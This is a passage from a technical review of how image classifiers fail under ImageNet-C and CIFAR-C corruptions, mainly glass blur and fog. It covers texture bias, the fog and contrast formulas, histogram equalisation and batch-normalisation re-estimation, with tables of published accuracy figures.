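Another explanation for the damage is that networks recognise objects by their texture, which glass blur disrupts, while people rely on shape, which it mostly preserves. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur or a wall of bottles. They define shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

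They tested this preference with 1,280 images in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, and used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Ten people saw each image for 300 milliseconds, with instructions that favoured neither cue.

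Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks. Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore the shape and name the texture, but this group still showed a substantial preference for shape. The networks' bias toward texture was weaker in a second test, which filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture.

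Networks can also classify many photographs from very small patches. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, which combine evidence from separate patches but ignore how the patches fit together. With patches of nine by nine pixels, a BagNet includes the right class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for a full ResNet-50. At the highest severity, glass blur moves pixels by up to four positions per pass, which is enough to disrupt most of the structure in a nine-pixel patch, but an animal's outline, perhaps 150 pixels across, would only become ragged.

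The texture and frequency explanations overlap, because much of texture is fine detail. But texture also depends on how that detail is arranged. Scrambling can leave much of the fine detail in fur while destroying the pattern of the hairs, so the texture explanation accounts for the harm from glass blur at CIFAR's level 1 more easily than the frequency explanation does. But Geirhos and colleagues used 224-pixel images, and their measurements don't show how far networks rely on texture in images 32 pixels wide.

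### Training on stylised images

To weaken the preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps the overall shapes, but the textures no longer indicate the class. A BagNet with nine-pixel patches got only 10.0% of the stylized images right within five guesses, which confirms that little useful local texture remained. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images chose shape over texture 81% of the time in the cue-conflict test, up from 22%.

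The next table shows corruption errors for four ResNet-50 networks, where lower is better. The network in the last column trained on both sets of images and then again on photographs alone.

| Corruption | Photographs | Stylised images | Both | Both, then photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 88.6 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 86.0 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 79.7 |
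| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 | 75.9 |
| Pixelation | 76.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 | 75.0 |
| JPEG | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 73.2 |
| Contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Fog | 66.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| Mean of all 15 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 73.8 |

Training only on stylised images raises accuracy on glass blur from about 27% to 30%, even though accuracy on clean photographs falls from 76% to 60%. Accuracy on defocus blur falls from about 39% to 27%, so glass blur again behaves more like noise than like other blurs. Geirhos and colleagues found the same weakness to blur when they tested the network on low-pass filtered images, and suggested that the paintings contain too much high-frequency detail and that the network relies on sharp edges. A network that uses shape still has to find the contours. Defocus blur softens them, while glass blur makes them irregular but leaves them roughly in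 place.

Training on both kinds of image works better. It lowers the corruption error for 13 of the 15 corruptions and reduces clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. But it raises accuracy on glass blur by less than six points, to about 32%, and hardly changes performance on fog. Glass blur still has the highest corruption error, and its improvement ranks only eighth of the 15, well behind pixelation and the three kinds of noise. If reliance on texture were the main reason that glass blur is so harmful, one would expect it to improve more than most corruptions.

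### Whether shape bias causes robustness

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gains to shape, arguing that noise and weather easily distort local textures while an object's shape stays relatively stable. Their own results don't fully support this. The network trained only on stylised images relies strongly on shape, yet its mean corruption error is slightly higher than the ordinary network's. AlexNet classified by shape more often than the other three networks in the original cue-conflict test, but it misclassifies more glass-blurred images than ResNet-50 does. Both comparisons are imperfect because the more shape-based network was also less accurate on clean images.

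*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested the link by increasing shape bias in a different way, training networks on edge maps. Another neural network produces these maps, which look like line drawings of the training images. Training on them increased shape bias but didn't consistently improve robustness, while training on stylised images increased both.

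The study suggests that stylisation works as data augmentation, by exposing the network to varied surface patterns, and that the shape bias may be mostly a by-product. If shape bias itself made networks robust, edge maps should have helped too. The data augmentation explanation would also account for why stylised training helps most with noise and pixelation, which alter surface patterns, and why the method in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* improved average accuracy on corrupted images by so little.

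Other kinds of augmentation have since done better than stylised training. A copy of the benchmark's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms lists a mean corruption error of 53.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, compared with 69.3 for training on photographs and stylised images together. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly altered settings. Like stylisation, this varies the images' surface patterns, but neither DeepAugment nor AugMix is designed to teach shape.

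## What fog does to an image and to a network

Unlike glass blur, which rearranges an image's fine detail, fog leaves every edge in place. It reduces contrast across the whole photograph and adds a broad pattern of light and dark. On ImageNet, the loss of contrast causes most of the drop in accuracy, and the added pattern matters mainly at the highest severity level.

### The fog formula

Let $x$ be a pixel's original value between 0 and 1, $m$ the largest value anywhere in the image, and $a$ the fog amplitude. $P$ is the value of a random cloud pattern at that pixel, also between 0 and 1. The code in YAMLE computes the foggy pixel as

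$$x' = (x + aP)\,\frac{m}{m+a}.$$

Adding the cloud can raise a pixel as high as $m + a$, and the multiplication brings that limit back down to $m$. With $g = m/(m+a)$, the same formula becomes

$$x' = g\,x + (1-g)\,mP.$$

A foggy image is therefore a weighted average of the photograph and a cloud. The photograph's weight, $g$, is the contrast gain, because it multiplies every brightness difference in the photograph. Many photographs contain a nearly white pixel, so $m$ is often close to 1 and the gain close to $1/(1+a)$. The table lists this gain for each level, along with the constant that controls the cloud's roughness.

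| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR: gain | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR: roughness constant | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| ImageNet: gain | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet: roughness constant | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

An image under the strongest ImageNet fog is one quarter photograph and three quarters cloud, while one under the mildest CIFAR fog is five sixths photograph. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) measured the gain of ImageNet fog on 1,000 everyday photographs. The averages at the five severities were 0.40, 0.33, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.24, almost exactly what the formula gives. Dark photographs lose more contrast than bright ones. If the brightest pixel is 0.6, an amplitude of 1.5 leaves a gain of 0.29 instead of 0.40.

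Fog also fades colours. The program adds the same cloud value to the red, green and blue channels, so the cloud is grey, and the differences between the channels shrink by the same gain as everything else.

### The cloud pattern

The program draws the cloud with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for generating artificial terrain. It works from coarse to fine:

1. Start with a grid of widely spaced points.
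2. Set the centre of each square to the average of its four corners plus a random offset.
3. Set the midpoint of each side to the average of the four nearest points plus another random offset.
4. Halve the spacing, reduce the range of the offsets, and repeat until every pixel has a value.
5. Shift and scale the result so that it runs from 0 to 1.

A lower roughness constant gives a rougher cloud because the offsets shrink more slowly. YAMLE's code divides the range of the offsets by the square of the constant each time the spacing halves. With a constant of 3, the range falls to a ninth at each step, which leaves little more than a smooth gradient. With 1.4, it only about halves, so smaller wisps remain visible. Even then, on a grid 256 pixels wide, the finest offsets are less than 1% as large as the first, so the roughest cloud is still mostly broad structure.

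Suppose a tree trunk has a value of 0.2 and a patch of sky far from it has 0.8. At a gain of 0.4, a cloud value of 0.7 over the trunk and 0.3 over the sky turns both into 0.50. Where the trunk meets the sky, however, the cloud has nearly the same value on both sides, so the edge keeps 40% of its original contrast. The cloud therefore disturbs comparisons between distant parts of an image much more than local ones, which fits the earlier finding that a high-pass filter helps an ImageNet network in fog.

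### Fog and reduced contrast

The contrast corruption uses almost the same formula,

$$x' = g\,x + (1-g)\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average value of the pixel's colour channel. It mixes the photograph with a uniform colour instead of a cloud. Comparing the two corruptions at the same gain therefore gives an estimate of how much harm the cloud does by itself.

The table below compares accuracy under fog and contrast at the same gain, using Ford and colleagues' results for Inception v3 on images without the extra JPEG compression. Only the first level of ImageNet fog has exactly the same gain as a level of the contrast corruption. For the other fog levels, accuracy under contrast is a linear estimate from the two nearest contrast levels. Clean accuracy is 75.9%.

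| Fog level | Gain | Accuracy under fog (%) | Accuracy under contrast at the same gain (%) | Further loss under fog (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 63.8 | 65.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 59.5 | 62.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 58.1 | 62.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 7.6 |

At level 1, lost contrast accounts for nearly all of the 8.6-point drop caused by fog. At level 5, it accounts for about 17 points of the 25-point drop, and the cloud accounts for the rest. The same calculation on the distributed, compressed files gives similar figures, with a further loss of 1.2 points at level 1 and 6.0 at level 5.

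These estimates are approximate. Accuracy falls faster as the gain decreases, so a straight line slightly understates accuracy under contrast, and therefore the harm from the cloud. Photographs without a white pixel have a lower gain under fog than the table assumes, which has the opposite effect. Fog also changes an image's average brightness and colour, while the contrast corruption preserves both.

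At equal gain, fog is more harmful than the contrast corruption. Contrast lowers average accuracy more on ImageNet only because its settings reduce the gain to as little as 0.05, while fog's gain stays around 0.25. The same comparison would be unreliable on CIFAR-10, where two networks of the same design differ by ten points in accuracy under contrast.

The cloud can also make the loss of contrast hard to detect with simple measurements. Fauzan and Surya first planned to measure fog by the spread of brightness values across the whole image, but from level 2 to level 5 this spread grew instead of falling, because the cloud added more variation than the photograph lost.

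### Training on noise with fog's frequencies

If fog is harmful because it changes low spatial frequencies, training a network to tolerate random changes at those frequencies should help. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding "fog noise" to the training images. This noise is a sum of waves with random strengths, scaled to match the average strength of each wave in the change that fog makes.

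Accuracy on fog fell at every level. The table compares these accuracies, in per cent, with Ford and colleagues' for networks of the same design, including one trained on ordinary Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1.

| Test | Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Normal (Yin and colleagues) | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
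| Fog | Fog noise (Yin and colleagues) | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |
| Fog | Gaussian noise (Ford and colleagues) | 91.5 | 86.1 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 38.0 |
| Contrast | Normal (Ford and colleagues) | 94.7 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 85.7 |
| Contrast | Gaussian noise (Ford and colleagues) | 90.5 | 77.1 | 63.7 | 43.7 | 19.4 |

From level 2 upwards, training with fog noise did less harm than training with Gaussian noise, so matching the frequencies may have helped a little. But both were much worse than using neither.

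Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. As evidence, they point out that accuracy falls much faster when they remove low frequencies from images than when they remove high ones.

This is plausible, but it doesn't fit all of their results. The network trained on fog noise did become more tolerant of single low-frequency waves, so the training had at least partly worked, yet the network still did worse on fog. The high-pass filter on ImageNet also shows that a network can do without the very lowest frequencies and lose only about one point of clean accuracy. And AutoAugment, a learned mixture of random image transformations, gave an ImageNet network both greater tolerance of low and middle frequencies and higher accuracy on fog, 65.3% compared with 57.2%.

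A second explanation follows from the formula. The change that fog makes to a pixel is

$$x' - x = (1-g)(mP - x).$$

Fog adds a cloud to the photograph and subtracts a fixed share of the photograph itself. The subtraction lowers the contrast. Fog noise keeps the strengths of the waves in the whole change but positions the waves at random, so it no longer subtracts the photograph. A network trained on fog noise is therefore given full-contrast images with patterns added, and no faint images.

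Noise training may even make faint images harder to recognise, because it trains a network to ignore weak variation. The brightness values in a CIFAR photograph typically have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. The strongest contrast setting, a gain of 0.15, reduces that to about 0.03, well below the strongest noise in Ford and colleagues' training. A network that has learned to treat variation of that size as noise would miss most of the object.

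The contrast results in the table support this explanation. The contrast corruption adds no pattern, yet Gaussian noise training lowers accuracy at level 5 from 85.7% to 19.4%. The normally trained network is more accurate on the strongest contrast corruption than on the strongest fog, while the noise-trained network is more accurate on the fog, which leaves the photograph less faint. Saikia and colleagues found that training on randomly altered contrast improves accuracy in fog, which also supports the explanation. However, none of these experiments used fog noise. A direct test would train one network on fog noise with the contrast lowered and another on fog noise with the contrast unchanged.

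### Equalising contrast before classification

If faintness is the main problem, restoring the contrast before classification should recover much of the lost accuracy. The standard method, histogram equalisation, replaces each pixel's value with the fraction of pixels in the image that are no brighter, so the output always uses the whole range from dark to light.

Equalisation should work almost perfectly against the contrast corruption, which preserves the order of the pixels from darkest to brightest within each colour channel. After equalisation, an image and its low-contrast copy are nearly identical, with small differences from rounding. Fog is harder to undo because the cloud changes this order. A dark pixel under a bright part of the cloud can end up brighter than a pale pixel elsewhere, and equalisation amplifies the cloud along with the photograph.

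Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) works on small tiles instead of the whole image and caps how much it amplifies contrast. The cloud is nearly uniform within a tile, so CLAHE should remove more of it than equalising the whole image would. But the cap should make CLAHE less effective against an extreme loss of contrast.

In *GC-ART*, Huang and Huang (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with each kind of preprocessing and tested them on the contrast corruption at ImageNet's harsher settings. They did not test fog. In *Rethinking Image Histogram Matching for Image Classification*, Otsuka, Shoji and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 daytime photographs in ten classes and tested them on 1,449 pictures of vehicles in real fog. Both groups applied the preprocessing during training and testing, and each also developed a method that learns to adjust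 an image's tones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Preprocessing | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, contrast | Daytime photographs | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 46.3 | 79.8 | 14.3 |
| Histogram equalisation | 89.8 | 89.1 | 79.9 | 31.5 |
| CLAHE | 90.0 | 58.7 | 82.8 | 38.5 |
| Each group's own learned method | 92.1 | 48.5 | 77.6 | 44.2 |

Histogram equalisation removes nearly all the harm from reduced contrast on CIFAR-10, but lowers accuracy on clean images by about 2.4 points. With equalisation, the network classifies 87.1% of images correctly even at a gain of 0.05, where an ordinary image file would keep only about 13 of its 256 levels per colour channel. Such images still contain the information the network needs, and without preprocessing it fails on them because they are faint.

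CLAHE does much worse than plain equalisation on the contrast corruption but better in real fog, as the reasoning above predicts. The two experiments also use different photographs and classes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Fog accounts for only part of the fall in accuracy from 79.8% to 14.3% on real foggy pictures. Otsuka and colleagues took these pictures from a different dataset, cropped them around vehicles and resized them to 224 pixels, so camera, framing and sharpness changed too. The gains from preprocessing are more informative because they are measured on the same foggy pictures. Equalisation adds 17 points and CLAHE 24, but even with the best method the network misclassifies more than half of the pictures. Blowing sand also covers a scene in pale haze, and there CLAHE helps even more, raising accuracy from 17.5% to 56.6%.

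CLAHE helps only a little on ImageNet-C as a whole. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained a ResNet-50 with it for five more epochs (passes through the training images), which lowered the network's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 74.5 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. That average includes many corruptions that CLAHE does not undo. *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (2025) describes a different contrast-based preprocessing method that improved accuracy on the fog and contrast corruptions in CIFAR-100-C, but not on several blurs, pixelation or JPEG compression.

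### Fog and distance

Real fog thickens with distance, whereas the benchmark's fog has the same gain across the whole picture. The usual physical model is Koschmieder's law. In the form that Fauzan and Surya use, the observed brightness $I$ of a point at distance $z$ is

$$I = J\,t + B\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta z},$$

where $J$ is the brightness without fog, $B$ is the brightness of the fog itself, and $\beta$ measures the fog's density. This is again a weighted average. In the physical law the veil is uniform and the gain $t$ falls with distance, while in the benchmark the gain is uniform and the veil varies at random.

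Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility $V$, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. Since $e^{-3.912}$ is about 0.02, $V = 3.912/\beta$. At a visibility of 100 metres, a dog two metres from the camera keeps 92% of its contrast, a car at ten metres 68%, and a house at fifty metres 14%. ImageNet's mildest fog leaves all three with about 40%.

The benchmark's fog therefore obscures close objects more than real fog would, and distant ones less. Many ImageNet photographs show a single object near the camera. Real fog with the same average loss of contrast would often leave that object clear and hide its background. It would probably do less harm than the benchmark's fog, unless a network relies heavily on the background.

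Fauzan and Surya worked out what density of real fog would leave each photograph with the same overall contrast as each level of ImageNet fog. They estimated distances with another neural network, so the results in metres depend on the accuracy of its scale. The median visibilities for levels 1 to 5 fell in a narrow range, at 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 metres. All were well above the 12 to 16 metres at which the small vision-language models they tested lost half of their accuracy above chance. A level of ImageNet fog doesn't correspond to any one density of real fog, because the matching visibility varied widely between photographs. At each level, the 90th percentile was six to eight times the 10th.

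### Synthetic fog as a guide to real fog

Testing a classifier in real fog is difficult because the same scene is rarely available without it. *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?* (2018) describes two partial solutions. One adds haze to clear photographs using estimated distances, which gives exact pairs but may not fully reproduce real haze. The other collects real hazy photographs from the internet and compares them with separate haze-free photographs of the same classes. The hazy set, Haze-20, has 4,610 images in 20 classes, according to *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (2018). Any difference in accuracy between the two sets also reflects their different objects and scenes.

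More direct comparisons of synthetic and real conditions come from semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, car or person. The ACDC dataset contains street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night, similar in content to the clear daytime scenes in the older Cityscapes dataset. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between models' average performance on the standard corruptions at severity level 3 and their performance on ACDC. The correlation was even stronger for performance on each model's worst corruption.

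Performance on synthetic fog alone predicts performance on ACDC much less well than an average over many corruptions does. In a similar analysis, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and the same for synthetic brightness. The average probably works better because it measures how good a model is in general, while performance on a single corruption also depends on that corruption's peculiarities, such as fog's random clouds and uniform gain.

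The ACDC scores combine fog with night, rain and snow, so the correlations are not a clean test of synthetic fog against real fog. Accuracy on a corruption that imitated fog perfectly might still correlate weakly with those scores. The correlations also reflect which models do better than others, not how much accuracy each one loses, so a model's drop of 19 or 31 points on ImageNet fog shouldn't be used to predict its losses on a foggy road.

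## Shifted feature statistics and what re-estimating them repairs

A network can fail on a faint photograph that still contains the information it needs. One reason is batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales features using averages recorded on the training images. Recomputing those averages on corrupted images, without labels or retraining, raises a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39% to 51%. It removes nearly half of the error that the strongest fog adds, but less than a tenth of what glass blur adds.

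### How batch normalisation works

*Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced the layer to speed up training. An ImageNet network with the layer needed 7% of the training steps to match its accuracy without it.

A convolutional network computes the same features at every position in an image, such as how strongly each small area resembles a vertical edge. For a feature with value $x$, the layer outputs

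$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are numbers learned in training, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of images. The network also keeps running averages of both, and after training it uses those fixed values for every image.

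Suppose a feature measures the difference between neighbouring pixels, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on clean images. Let $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = -0.6$, and suppose the next step sets negative values to zero, as it does in most of these networks. An edge with a difference of 0.2 becomes 0.2/0.2 − 0.6 = 0.4, which passes to the next layer. If a corruption halves the contrast, the difference falls to 0.1. The layer still divides by 0.2, so the result is 0.1/0.2 − 0.6 = −0.1, which the next step sets to zero. The later layers then receive no signal from this feature for the edge, although the edge is still in the image. The feature's standard deviation across the halved-contrast images is 0.1, and dividing by that instead gives 0.1/0.1 − 0.6 = 0.4 again.

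Features of this kind respond only to differences, so recomputing their statistics cancels a uniform loss of contrast almost exactly. Fog should be harder to repair because it also adds a cloud. Glass blur should be harder still because it scrambles the image, and rescaling can strengthen the false edges this creates as well as the real ones.

### Recomputing the statistics

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested the repair on ImageNet-C in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020). They left the weights unchanged and replaced the recorded means and variances with values computed from images that all had the same corruption at the same severity. The mean corruption error of a normally trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 62.2. All 25 ImageNet networks they took from a standard software library also improved, typically by about 10 points. *Evaluating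 Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposed the same repair at about the same time.

A small batch gives unreliable statistics, so Schneider and colleagues also mixed the old and new values:

$$\bar{\mu} = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+N}.$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the training statistics, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ come from $n$ test images, and $N$ sets how many images the training statistics count for. Using one corrupted image with $N = 16$ lowered the error to 71.4, and using eight with a suitable $N$ lowered it to 65.0.

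In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, re-estimating the batch normalization statistics from 32 corrupted images made every normally trained network more accurate on average, by 5 to 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 4 to 13 on CIFAR-100-C and 5 to 10 on ImageNet-C. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s gained about 3 points on CIFAR-10-C and about 15 on ImageNet-C. The early layers matter most. Re-estimating the statistics in only the first third of a ResNet-18 raised its CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 73.9% to 83.1%, nearly as much as doing so throughout the network (84.3%), while re-estimating only the last third did not help.

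The same study also corrected the mean and the variance separately. On CIFAR-10-C, correcting only the variance raised a ResNet-56's accuracy from 70.7% to 81.6%, slightly more than correcting both, while correcting only the mean added one point. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 improved only when both were corrected together. The shrinking in the example above therefore describes the problem fairly well on CIFAR-10 but only partly on ImageNet.

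### Which corruptions recover

*Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Roy, Moulick and colleagues, 2026) reports errors before and after re-estimation at severity level 5 on all three datasets. Its CIFAR figures match those in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022), which also supplies the CIFAR-10 starting error for the contrast corruption.

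The table gives error rates in per cent. Added error is the error on corrupted images minus the clean error, and the brackets show the share of it that the repair removes. These shares assume clean errors of about 5% on CIFAR-10, 23.7% on CIFAR-100 and 23.9% on ImageNet.

| Corruption, level 5 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 26.0 → 15.3 (51%) | 50.3 → 41.5 (33%) | 75.6 → 52.0 (46%) |
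| Contrast | 46.7 → 12.6 (82%) | 55.1 → 30.3 (79%) | 94.6 → 83.2 (16%) |
| Glass blur | 54.3 → 35.3 (39%) | 54.1 → 41.9 (40%) | 90.2 → 84.7 (8%) |
| Defocus blur | 46.9 → 12.8 (81%) | 29.3 → 27.6 (30%) | 82.1 → 85.0 (−5%) |
| Gaussian noise | 72.3 → 28.1 (66%) | 73.0 → 42.1 (63%) | 97.8 → 84.9 (17%) |
| Shot noise | 65.7 → 26.1 (65%) | 68.0 → 40.7 (62%) | 97.1 → 84.0 (18%) |
| Impulse noise | 72.9 → 36.3 (54%) | 39.4 → 42.7 (−21%) | 98.1 → 84.2 (19%) |
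| Mean of all 15 | 43.5 → 20.4 (60%) | 46.4 → 35.4 (48%) | 82.0 → 68.5 (23%) |

As expected, contrast recovers much more than glass blur on both CIFAR datasets. The result for fog is mixed. On ImageNet-C, fog recovers 24 points and glass blur recovers fewer than six. On CIFAR-10-C, fog recovers fewer points than glass blur but a somewhat larger share, and on CIFAR-100-C it recovers fewer points and a smaller share.

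On CIFAR-10-C, glass blur causes only seven points more error than defocus blur before the feature statistics are re-estimated, but nearly three times as much error afterwards. Rescaling can amplify the fine detail that defocus blur weakens, but it cannot remove the false detail that glass blur adds. On ImageNet-C, the strongest defocus blur averages over a disk 20 pixels wide, which probably leaves too little detail to amplify.

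*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested the same CIFAR-10 network design at all five severity levels. Re-estimation raised average accuracy by 26 percentage points on noise, 14 on blurs, 7 on digital corruptions and 5 on weather. It slightly lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 combinations of corruption and level: the three mildest levels of brightness, the two mildest of fog, and the mildest level each of contrast and defocus blur. The network was already at least 90% accurate in these seven cases, so there was little to repair.

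### Why contrast recovers so little on ImageNet-C

The strongest contrast setting multiplies contrast by 0.05 on ImageNet and 0.15 on CIFAR. In principle, rescaling could undo either change. Rounding to 256 brightness levels does little harm even at 0.05, because restoring the contrast would turn the rounding errors into noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the mildest ImageNet noise.

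The light JPEG compression of the distributed ImageNet-C files is a more likely cause, because it discards small variations first, and almost all the variation in an image this faint is small.

A second likely cause is that the contrast corruption shrinks differences within each image but leaves each image's average brightness unchanged. Suppose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2 within images, and the images' averages have a standard deviation of 0.1. A feature that measures brightness then has a total standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.22$, and after normalisation its variation within an image has a standard deviation of 0.89. A gain of 0.05 shrinks the variation within an image to 0.01, but the total falls only to about 0.10. Normalising with the re-estimated statistics therefore raises the variation within an image to only 0.10, compared with 0.29 at CIFAR's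 gain of 0.15. Histogram equalisation avoids this problem because it adjusts each image separately, which may be why it worked so well on CIFAR-10 even at a gain of 0.05.

### The CIFAR-100 network

The CIFAR-100-C column may not represent a normally trained network. Wang, Fink and colleagues took their ResNeXt-29 from the paper that introduced AugMix, so it was probably trained with that augmentation. The errors also suggest this, because impulse noise causes far less error than Gaussian noise (39.4% against 73.0%), whereas the normally trained CIFAR-100 network in *PRIME* did about equally badly on both.

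In *NOTE* (2022), re-estimation reduced the average error of a ResNet-18 trained without AugMix from 66.6% to 46.6% on CIFAR-100-C at level 5. This is a gain of 20 points, compared with 11 for the AugMix network. Augmentation and re-estimation may therefore repair some of the same damage. The weak recovery of fog on CIFAR-100-C could be particular to the AugMix network.

### How much shifted statistics explain

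Schneider and colleagues conclude that differences in the features' means and variances can explain most of the accuracy lost on corrupted images. Their results support a weaker claim, since corruption lowers the ResNet-50's average accuracy by about 37 points and re-estimating these statistics restores 11.5 of them, or 31%.

They also measured how far each corruption moves the statistics. For one feature, their normalised squared distance is

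$$\widetilde{W}^2 = \frac{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2 + (\sigma_t-\sigma_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2}.$$

In the earlier example, halving the contrast gives a distance of $(0.1-0.2)^2/0.2^2 = 0.25$. Averaged over the network, the distance correlates well with error, especially among corruptions of the same kind. It also correlates with the error that remains after re-estimating the statistics, so a large shift may partly just indicate a strong corruption, which does other damage as well.

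Schneider and colleagues then took one extra corruption from each group and used it to predict the errors on the group's other corruptions from their distances. The predictions were about 4 points too low for noise, 10 for blurs and 11 for weather. Equal shifts therefore don't cause equal numbers of errors, even within a group.

If re-estimating the statistics restores accuracy, that is strong evidence that useful information survived the corruption, because the weights stay the same. Failure is harder to interpret, because the corruption may have destroyed the information or the network may need different features to use it.

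### Small batches, mixed corruptions and uneven classes

Re-estimating the statistics from too few images can increase errors. When Schneider and colleagues gave the training statistics almost no weight ($N = 1$), the mean corruption error was 118 with one image, 81 with four and 72 with eight, compared with 76.7 without re-estimation. Using 32 images gave most of the benefit. Small networks may need more. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, re-estimation with 32 images lowered a ResNet-20's accuracy on level 3 brightness changes from 90.4% to 82.6%, although those changes had barely harmed it before. Its accuracy on level 3 contrast stayed at 80.6%, so errors in the estimates may have cancelled a real gain.

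The images also need to share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severity levels together, re-estimation lowered the ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Faint images need a smaller variance and noisy images often need a larger one, so an average over both suits neither. A running average adjusts slowly, and *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) reports that networks need many consecutive batches of a new corruption to adapt.

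A batch dominated by a few classes can do much more harm. In *NOTE*, re-estimation lowered error on CIFAR-10-C from 42.3% to 21.6% when images arrived in random order, but raised it to 73.4% when images of the same class arrived close together. Even under the brightness corruption, error rose from 8.5% to 68.7%. If most images in a batch show ships, the features ships share raise the batch mean, and subtracting that mean removes the evidence for a ship. A camera filming one scene for several minutes could easily produce such batches.

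### Networks without batch normalisation

Networks without batch normalisation also lose much of their accuracy on corrupted images, even though they have no recorded averages to go out of date. Group normalisation, for example, calculates its statistics separately for each image, from groups of features. A ResNet-50 that Schneider and colleagues trained with it had a mean corruption error of 72.4, only a little better than the ordinary network's 76.7 and much worse than that network achieves once its statistics are re-estimated. They got a similar result (72.0) with Fixup, a method of setting a network's initial weights that makes normalisation unnecessary.

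*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) compares networks with and without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10-C. Only the noise corruptions showed a clear difference. For the rest, batch normalisation helped about as often as it hurt, so it is unlikely to be the main reason that glass blur or fog is harmful.

Re-estimation can even hurt a network that barely uses batch normalisation. Wang, Fink and colleagues tested Segformer, a transformer that labels street scenes and has only one batch normalisation layer, on the real weather photographs in ACDC, processing one image at a time. In fog, re-estimation lowered its score for overlap between predicted and true regions from 69.1% to 62.3%.

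Re-estimation has little left to repair in some networks. Schneider and colleagues tested two ResNeXt-101 networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Re-estimation left the smaller network's mean corruption error practically unchanged (51.7 to 51.6) and raised the larger one's from 45.7 to 47.3.

### Adapting more than the statistics

Re-estimation is the simplest form of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network using unlabelled test images. Tent, a widely used method, also changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the network's predictions more confident. RDumb works similarly but periodically restores the original network.

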